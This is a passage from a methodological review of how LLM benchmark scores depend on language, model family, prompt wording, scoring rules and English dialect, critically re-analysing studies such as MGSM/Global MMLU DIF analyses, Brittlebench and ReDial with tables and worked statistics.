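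In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied DIF analysis to two translated benchmarks, MGSM (grade-school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). They tested open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and compared each language with English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
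| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Items in each language | 250 | 400 |
| Tested items with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift was equivalent to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. Among items with significant DIF, it was about 38 points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

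These figures leave out any difficulty that a language adds to every item, because the researchers tested whether each item was harder or easier than expected given the overall difficulty of the language. The same models took every version, so the researchers could instead have compared each model's results across languages.

The 48.3% also depends on how the anchors were chosen. For each benchmark, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and 187 tested items, so the 48.3% is a share of only the less stable items. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share of all 250 items would be about 36%.

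Stable items can still be biased anchors. If translation made three quarters of the items harder by the same amount, the anchors would probably come from those items, and the unchanged quarter would be wrongly flagged for DIF.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes more from particular items than from whole languages, and suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. That may be right for some items, but the high rates for Swahili and Telugu could also arise if small open models know those languages poorly. Guessing could add to the effect on Global MMLU. If weak Swahili reduced every model to picking one of four options at random, the share of models answering correctly would fall to 25% on a question where it was 95% in English, but would not change on a question where it was already 25%. The DIF test used the Rasch model, which has no term for guessing, so this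 single cause could appear in the results as large differences between items.

Item difficulties kept their order across languages better in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of DIF of the six subject areas, at 45.1%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 23.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the difficulty rankings would therefore have picked the wrong subjects to check. One possible reason for the mismatch is that difficulties in scientific subjects are more spread out, so an item can shift a long way without passing many others.

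Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt, while a shift from formal to casual English changes far fewer, so these percentages are a poor guide to the size of style effects. But the study shows that about 100 models can be enough to find items whose results change unusually when their form changes.

### Differences between model families

A DIF analysis can also compare groups of models on the same prompts. Developers train their models on different data, so a benchmark may not measure the same thing in all of them. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU (the English original of Global MMLU), which has about 14,000 questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A gain of ten percentage points in law raises the total score by 1.3 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by 0.2. Training on legal texts could therefore raise a model's score above a close rival's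 without making the model better at anything else.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much such differences matter for rankings. They took existing results on five benchmarks and sorted the models into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They divided the accounts that had published the models into two halves, so that no account's models appeared in both.
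2. In one half, they estimated how much each item favored some families over others among models with similar patterns of ability.
3. They kept the 50% of items that favored families least, choosing within each topic and difficulty level and weighting them to preserve the benchmark's original mix.
4. They scored the models in the other half on this shorter test, then repeated the process with the halves exchanged.

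The shorter tests ranked the models in almost the same order as the full ones, with a Kendall's tau between 0.900 and 0.948. Zheng and Yang then looked at pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full tests were within one percentage point of each other. Any shorter test will reverse some of these pairs by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random tests with the same length and mix of items.

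| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the low-DIF test | Reversed on a typical random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point was almost useless for predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF test, because the share of these pairs that reversed was close to the 50% expected by chance. On the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF test reversed more pairs than any of the 1,000 random tests. The excess remained when the random tests also matched the low-DIF test in how well their items separated strong models from weak ones.

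WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Its items favored particular families, and the same patterns appeared in both halves of the data. But removing the items with the most DIF reversed no more pairs than removing items at random, which reversed about a third of them. So reliable DIF does not necessarily change a ranking, and a ranking can be fragile for reasons unrelated to DIF.

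In the other benchmarks, differences between model families explained only part of the effect. Pairs from the same family also reversed order more often on the low-DIF tests than on random tests, by about 10 percentage points, although the excess was larger for pairs from different families. No family gained from the low-DIF tests on every benchmark. When Zheng and Yang estimated ability by a different method, the excess in the four benchmarks ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points, compared with 16.9 to 28.6 before, so its size depends a good deal on how ability is estimated.

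Zheng and Yang also checked whether the content of the items explained the DIF. Two language models labeled 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar items without knowing which were which. No type of content was reliably more common among the high-DIF items, though the differences between families may come from finer details than the labels covered. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the low-DIF tests are better, and removing high-DIF items could stop a test from measuring abilities on which the families really differ.

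### People and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-item mathematical section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each took both tests 20 times. The researchers pooled the 120 runs as a focal group and matched them with people who had similar scores on the other items.

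The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 items, and logistic regression flagged 20. The Mantel-Haenszel test also flagged all 20 of those, but in the opposite direction. On chemistry item 16, for example, 91.7% of the chatbots' answers were right and 42.9% of the students', yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list the item as a disadvantage for chatbots. The two groups had similar overall scores, so matching them by score is unlikely to have reversed that gap. Because all 20 items are reversed, a sign error in the Mantel-Haenszel results seems more likely than a disagreement between the methods.

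To estimate false positives, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many items occasionally, some in up to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged three items in at least 16% of the runs. Those three were poor items, since students who got them right did hardly better on the rest of the test than students who got them wrong. The researchers recommend removing such items and then using logistic regression.

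This check is worth using in other studies, but it does not account for repeated runs. Its samples consisted of different people, whose answers are independent, while the real focal group consisted of six chatbots that each answered 20 times. The check therefore cannot show how many items the method would flag only because it counted each chatbot 20 times. The chatbots' scores also formed two clusters, one for the older models and one for the newer, which makes it harder to match them with people of the same ability.

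Two chemistry experts then examined the ten chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged. Chatbots did relatively well on questions designed to catch common student misconceptions, and relatively badly on questions with diagrams, long calculations or subtle wording. In one item, the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions" implied that gas volumes could be used in place of amounts of gas. If the chatbots failed because they missed this clue, more explicit wording might have helped them without changing the chemistry. However, the experts knew which items favored the chatbots and did not examine any unflagged items for comparison.

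Neither these three studies nor the earlier DIF studies discussed in Zheng and Yang's review compare registers or dialects of one language. The closest is the University of Washington dissertation on measurement non-invariance, which treats prompt formats as groups. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Dhar and colleagues needed only about 280 hours on a single graphics processor to run their hundred or so models in all the languages.

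### Can item response theory cope with so few models?

A human testing program may have thousands of people and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks tend to have far more items and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how four estimation methods perform under these conditions, using 18,000 simulated settings based on six benchmarks. Because the data were simulated, they could compare each method's estimates with the true parameter values. Traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster ones could misestimate item properties and misrank models when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

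Dhar and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in real data when they fitted the same responses with two estimation methods. For the Rasch model, the two methods' item difficulties had an average rank correlation of 0.93. When the model included discrimination, the discriminations correlated at only 0.13, and when it also included guessing, even the difficulties were nearly uncorrelated (−0.06). The researchers rejected one of the methods for the more complex models because its built-in assumptions had overwhelmed the data, which someone using only that method might not have noticed.

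*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that 12 models were enough for stable estimates of item difficulty. It estimated difficulties from 12 models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters, then repeated the analysis with one model left out at a time. This shows that no single model determines the result, but it cannot show that a different 12 would give similar difficulties. DIF analysis is also more demanding, because it needs the difference between two estimates for every item.

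The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answer depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Rasch difficulty estimates seem fairly reliable when the set of language models is varied. Discrimination estimates are much less reliable, which makes non-uniform DIF hard to study. Dhar and colleagues tested only for differences in difficulty, because discriminations varied too much between languages to provide anchors.

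*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 study of 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions. That could save a lot of money, but a small set of questions can predict the full score well even if both sets use the same formal style and fail to reveal the same weakness.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have studied whole-test invariance more with personality questionnaires than with benchmarks, and the results are mostly discouraging. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. On a five-point scale, the tendency to agree regardless of content averaged about zero in people, 0.6 in GPT-4 and 1.5 in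 the other two models.

The researchers then had the models answer a second questionnaire many times, either as different imagined people or with a fixed answer to the first question. In human data, the questions fall into five groups, one for each trait. No model reproduced that pattern in any setup, so even configural invariance failed and the models' scores could not be compared with human scores.

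For example, the questionnaire item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In the 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues, its loading on that trait was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. But the GPT-4 sample was one model answering 100 times. Differences between its runs may be mostly random, in which case we should expect a low loading even from a questionnaire that could distinguish one model from another.

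In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) avoided both problems by using 25 different models and writing new items about model behaviors, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, but Contreras weighted the answers so that the sample size was 25 rather than 750. The analysis found five factors that were nearly the same in both halves of the data. The overall fit was still poor, with a CFI of 0.646, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

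The results also depended heavily on the type of item. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements to agree or disagree with and five scenarios with four possible responses. The models' ranking on the statements was unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios (the average correlation was −0.07). This is not a clean test of style, because five scenarios make a noisy measure and they differ from the statements in more than format. But answers within each type were very consistent, so a researcher who used only one type would have seen no sign of the problem.

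Factor analysis may be more useful for ordinary benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes using it to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or things like formatting. With parallel forms, an evaluator could see whether the casual items share a factor that the formal ones lack. That factor would measure how well models handle casual English.

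### Reliability or invariance?

Some researchers would not call the effect of prompt wording a failure of invariance. Lin classes consistency across equivalent prompts as parallel-forms reliability, which measures how much a score varies when the evaluator swaps one version of a test for another. In Lin's scheme, measurement invariance does not apply to a study of a single model, but it may become necessary when researchers compare several models, or sets of prompts that differ systematically.

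Unreliability and style effects need different remedies, because averaging over wordings reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent effect of style. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings and is also 4 points lower in casual English than in formal English. Averaging over ten wordings cuts the standard deviation to about 1.6 points, but if all ten are casual, the average will still be about 4 points below the formal score. If half are formal and half casual, the average will be about 2 points below the formal score and 2 above the casual one, and a reader who sees only that average cannot tell that the styles differ.

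An evaluator can report that one model's score fell by 4 points on the casual form without assuming anything about invariance or latent abilities. The evaluator needs such assumptions to put results from both forms on one scale, for example to compare a model tested on the formal form with another tested on the casual form.

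## How much do capability scores depend on prompt wording and format?

Most benchmark prompts consist of a question and a template, which is the fixed text around every question. The template includes the instructions, labels such as "Answer:" and the layout of the answer options. Researchers in 2023 and 2024 found that small changes to the template could move scores by tens of points, even though the question stayed the same. A 2025 study traced much of that effect to the rules for scoring answers.

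### Colons and synonyms

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the question. They kept the instructions and examples fixed and changed only separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. They tried ten randomly chosen formats per task and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst. The spread reached 76 points for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5 points.

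In one task, the model sorted passages into four kinds of stereotype. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the low score.

The spread also grows as more formats are tested, because a new format can widen the range but never narrow it. With 320 formats per task, the median spread for LLaMA-2-70B was 17.1 points. No format suited every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

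In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how rewording instructions affects scores, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million prompts. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo write many versions of the instructions and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 versions per task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

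In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two versions of the prompt ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This overstates the typical disagreement, because 175 versions make more than 15,000 pairs and the researchers were looking for the pair that disagreed most. But agreement across all the versions was also weak on ten tasks, all simple word puzzles.

Mizrahi and colleagues argued that evaluators should test many versions and choose a summary that fits their purpose. A company that will use one fixed template needs the model's maximum accuracy over templates, while a developer describing a new model should report the average. For products in which users write their own prompts, they proposed a combined score:

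combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A developer who saw only the maximum would have ranked it joint first.

In both studies, some of the variation may have come from the scoring method rather than the models. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two words was longer, and putting quotation marks around the words raised its score from 4% to 70%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring script had probably failed to recognize many of the answers to the unquoted version. Sclar and colleagues tested the same kinds of format change under two scoring rules. Small changes moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when the response had to begin with the expected answer, but in only 11% when they scored whichever answer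 the model assigned the highest probability.

### When the scoring rule is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this suspicion on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three requiring a written answer, with twelve templates each. They applied the conventional scoring rules where they could, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

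The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, average accuracy was 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The ranking of models also varied less between templates. The next table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

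| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule was log-likelihood scoring. An evaluator who uses it never reads a response. For each option *aᵢ*, the evaluator computes the probability that the model would continue the prompt with that option, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice:

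choice = the option *aᵢ* with the highest log *P*(*aᵢ* | prompt)

One template instructed the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will give nearly all its probability to "I" as the next word and almost none to "A", "B", "C" or "D". Suppose the evaluator compares only the probabilities of those four letters, and the model gives 0.0004 to A and 0.0003 to C, the correct option. The evaluator records A and marks the answer wrong, although the model might have written "I have chosen option C".

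Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a reason why these probabilities move so easily. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are a model's internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning, then approximately

|log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

The left side is the change in the log probability of the next piece of text, *y*. The right side is the sensitivity of that probability to small changes in the representation, multiplied by the distance between the two representations. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, that distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last, so the model did not process the two prompts as nearly the same input. A high limit allows a large change but does not prove that one occurs, and the approximation is reliable only for small distances. Liu and Chu also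 found that templates typically affected the models' raw output scores more than the questions did, but tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

Strict matching causes a similar problem with written answers, as it did with the changed spellings and dates on DROP. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the conventional scoring rule gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

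A mechanical rule can work well if it allows for different forms of the same answer. The rule for MATH simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Older models improved too. With a judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Some of the large effects in the early studies probably also came from scoring that missed correct answers in unexpected forms.

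Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested log-likelihood scoring more cleanly by training one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had seen the same facts. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% under log-likelihood scoring. Correcting for the length of the options widened the gap. When the models wrote out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

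Janeiro and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood scoring favors models that are familiar with the wording of the options. Their written test was much harder for both models, so it might have missed a real difference in knowledge. But when they scored each option by the most probable of up to six wordings, the gap between the models fell below one point.

### What better grading does not remove

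Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average scores when the template changes, but much weaker for other changes of style, because the wording of the questions never changed. GPT-4o wrote the templates, and those for the multiple-choice benchmarks were all neutral instructions, such as "Select the correct answer based on your understanding", with none written like a hurried text message.

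Even with these mild changes, individual answers were less stable than the averages. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's responses to 50 questions. The verdict was the same across all twelve templates for only 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, it was 86%. Gemma-2's score there barely moved between templates, yet about one question in seven switched between right and wrong at least once. Most of the changes must have canceled out, as in the earlier example with 30 changed items.

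An answer has many chances to change across twelve templates, so the rate for a single rewording should be lower than 27%. People graded these responses, so an overly strict scoring rule cannot explain the changes. Grades from a judge model would be weaker evidence on this point. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge model can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on single items when the evaluator rewords its instructions.

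The rankings on GPQA are another exception. When a judge graded the answers, the correlation was 0.90 across all seven models but only 0.50 across the four small open ones, since closely matched models change places more easily. Someone choosing among those four could not rely on one template, even with good grading.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) went beyond templates and reworded the questions themselves. They gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem, and used a language model as judge. On average, answers to 67.2% of problems switched between right and wrong at least once. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K as originally worded but got only 38.2% of the problems right in every version.

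That 38.2% is the share of problems Phi-4 solved in every version, not its score in any single style. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version of each problem would score about 95% in any one style but solve only 34% of the problems in all 21 versions. The same caution applies to the study's headline figure, an average gap of 74.7 points between best and worst cases, because it uses the best and worst wording for each problem separately.

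Some of the rewordings also changed more than style. The most damaging kind split a problem into a series of smaller questions, and the models then failed 48.9% of the problems they had previously answered correctly. In the published example, Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to find the total thickness of four books. The paper prints only part of that rewording, a series of questions that doesn't include the books' measurements. If the full version also lacked them, Phi-4 was correct and the item was faulty. Language models checked the rewordings and the answers, and no person verified either. When other models did these checks, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

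Adding whitespace to word problems turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, though it can hardly change a problem's meaning. This is probably the study's best evidence that some of the sensitivity comes from the models themselves. Its claim that the best models depend most on wording is less convincing. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points from rewording but can lose up to 95, so the pattern mostly follows from the high starting scores.

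### Results for frontier models

The models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two of the strongest models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on average over six multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the worst result within each kind of change. Padding means adding spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the start and end of the prompt.

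| Model | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.61 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score, but GPT-5 lost 5.66 points, which is enough to decide many comparisons between models. The researchers ran each test only once, so some of that loss may be random variation. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized language may have made some questions easier. The models had to answer with a letter, so part of Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 21.61 points could come from answers in the wrong format.

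A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The changes included typing errors, and a swap between two neighboring models counted as a changed ranking.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. If a model gets item *i* right in a share *pᵢ* of its versions, and *P* is its average accuracy, the prompt's share of the variance is

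average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *P*(1 − *P*).

For a model with an average accuracy of 90%, the prompt's share is 0 if the model always fails the same tenth of the items, and 100% if it fails each item in a tenth of that item's versions. The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, again with typing errors included.

Wording may matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures structural novelty by having models invent creatures, compared its original prompt with five rewordings. Scores changed most for Mistral Large 4, which scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings. The highest score came from a version that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives. This version may have changed the request as well as its style, because it tells the model what to describe.

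### Questions without a right answer

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three questionnaires about politics and values and three benchmarks that have right answers. It measured consistency, the share of prompt versions in which a model gave its most common answer to a question. Average consistency was 0.849 on the benchmarks and 0.787 on the questionnaires.

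| Change to the prompt | Questions with a right answer | Questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Replacing words with synonyms produced almost no difference between the two kinds of question, but changing the layout produced a large one. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a model has no correct answer to rely on, it may treat the question's presentation as a cue about how to respond.

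The figures for option order look too low. A model that gets 80% of questions right in every order must be at least 80% consistent, unless the researchers compared the letters it chose instead of the options those letters stood for. The paper describes converting substituted labels back to their original meanings, but not doing the same for reordered options. Without the option-order row, the table's averages are 0.904 and 0.853, so the gap between the two kinds of question remains.

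An inconsistent answer matters more in a study of political values, because the answer itself is the finding. Changing the prompt's layout could make the same model appear to hold a different opinion.

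## How much do capability scores depend on dialect, spelling and non-native English?

Most of the templates and paraphrases in those studies were in correct standard English, but many people write to language models in a dialect, in English they are still learning, or with typing errors. Estimates of how much this lowers capability scores range from zero to more than 20 percentage points, partly because researchers produced the text and counted the errors in different ways.

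### Questions rewritten by speakers

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions, each in both standard English and African American English. The questions came from seven benchmarks of programming, logic, mathematics and planning. Thirteen speakers of African American English rewrote them, keeping the numbers, conditions and technical details. Other speakers checked that the new versions sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that nothing essential was missing.

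| Model | Standard English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |

Across all 13 models, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. A paired test found a significant drop for every model except Llama 3 8B.

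About 80% of GPT-4o's large drop came from the 240 planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% on the standard version to 31.2% on the dialect version. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, it scored 76.2% and 66.2% on the same questions, and its overall loss shrank to about 4 points. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o usually reasoned through the standard version without being told to, but answered the dialect version immediately. If so, the dialect changed the model's approach to the task more than its understanding of it.

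Some of the programming errors were misreadings. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark instead of an instruction to use that name. Automatic tests call a function by its name, so otherwise correct code fails if the function has the wrong name.

ReDial also contained duplicates and faulty questions, such as one that asked for a number in the "newman conway python_function" instead of the Newman–Conway sequence. *The Dialect Tax* rebuilt the benchmark in 2026 to fix these problems and reran it. The gap remained in every model family and size tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nine small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, scored an average of 3.09 points lower in the dialect.

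### Dialect produced by rules

Paying speakers to rewrite questions is slow, so many researchers use Multi-VALUE, a program that applies documented grammatical rules to standard English. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* to rewrite questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU in six varieties of English. They left the answer options and supporting passages unchanged. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which are all small or old by now.

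Pan and colleagues reported the results in two ways. One compares accuracy on all the reworded questions, and the other uses only the questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. Singaporean English usually did the most damage:

| Model and benchmark | Change on all reworded questions | Change on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | −3.1 | −7.7 |
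| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | −5.6 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | −2.8 | −11.2 |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | 0.0 | −21.6 |

The study's headline figure, a reduction of up to 20%, comes from the last column. Pan and colleagues preferred this measure because it identifies questions that a model can answer in standard English but not in a dialect. But it would show a drop even if dialect had no effect.

### The trap of counting only correct answers

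Here is what the last row of the table means for 1,000 MMLU questions:

| | Right in Singaporean English | Wrong in Singaporean English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English | 267 | 74 | 341 |
| Wrong in standard English | 74 | 585 | 659 |
| Total | 341 | 659 | 1,000 |

Gemma 2B lost 74 of its 341 right answers, which is the 21.6% in the table, but it gained just as many on questions it had first answered wrong. An evaluator who looks only at the first row counts the losses and misses the gains. Gemma 2B scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses that it would not reliably repeat on a second version of the questions.

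Suppose a model has a chance *pᵢ* of answering item *i* correctly on any attempt, and style makes no difference. Among the items it gets right the first time, the share it then gets wrong is on average

false drop = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / average of *pᵢ*.

If *pᵢ* is 0.8 for every item, the false drop is 0.16/0.8, or 20 points. If the model instead always succeeds on 80% of the items and always fails on the rest, its accuracy is the same but the false drop is zero. We therefore cannot work out from accuracy alone how much of a reported drop is false.

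The remedy is to test the model on the standard English version twice. If the model gets 80% of the items it first answered correctly right again in standard English, and 74% of them right in the dialect, the dialect's effect is 6 points, not 26. When the scoring involves no randomness, an identical prompt always gets an identical answer, so the second version should be a plain standard English paraphrase, which changes the wording but not the dialect. Comparing average accuracy over all the items also avoids the problem, as long as both averages cover the same items.

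Pan and colleagues' scores also need to be compared on the same questions. For GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, the largest drop they list across all reworded questions is 6.1 points, for Chicano English. But the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 questions that the rules changed, while the standard English score covers 11,672. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.4% on the changed questions and still answered correctly 95.2% of those it had got right in standard English. It therefore scored at most 65.4/0.952 = 68.7% on the same questions in standard English, so the drop on those questions was at most 3.3 points.

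Counting only questions that a model first answered correctly can also exaggerate the effect of a single dialect rule. Pan and colleagues again counted this way when they tested rules individually. They found three that each accounted for at least 45% of a dialect's performance loss on the questions they applied to: "y'all" for "you", "it" in place of "there", and leaving out forms of "be". If any rewording would have made many of those answers wrong, a single harmless change could seem to cause much of the loss.

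Across all the reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini still lost between 0.1 and 3.1 points on BoolQ and SciQ, depending on the dialect. These figures are a better guide than the headline result, and most are too consistent in direction to dismiss.

### What each kind of dialect text can show

Rewriting text with rules lets a researcher change one grammatical feature in thousands of questions and repeat the experiment exactly, but the results don't show how often people write that way. Multi-VALUE uses records of spoken English to set how often each rule applies, and its default settings give rare rules more weight to make the test harder.

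Rule-based conversion leaves out much of what dialect speakers do. ReDial's human versions change whole phrases, such as "encode the answer" to "wrap it up", which no rule about verbs or articles would produce. When Lin and colleagues added dialect features to the standard questions by rule, the models' scores fell less than on the human versions, even at the highest density of features. GPT-4o's performance also correlated more strongly with how often an item contained words typical of the human versions (−0.32) than with the rule-based features (−0.26).

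The human versions are closer to real usage, but some of the extra drop in scores may come from the rewriting itself rather than the dialect. For example, "wrap it up" is vaguer than "encode the answer" in any dialect. A useful control would be to have another group of people freely rewrite the same questions in standard English. An even more direct test, as with translated items, would be to have speakers of the dialect answer both versions.

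Even human rewrites are translations of exam questions, which few people would write in that form. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) instead used 100 segments of recorded conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning identified dialect features in them well, scoring 0.91 out of 1, but it used fewer of those features than the speakers did when it continued a conversation. Real conversation has no matching standard-dialect version with a known answer, so it can't be used to measure how much a dialect lowers scores. Researchers need parallel versions of the same questions for that, even though these are somewhat artificial.

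### Vietnamese dialects

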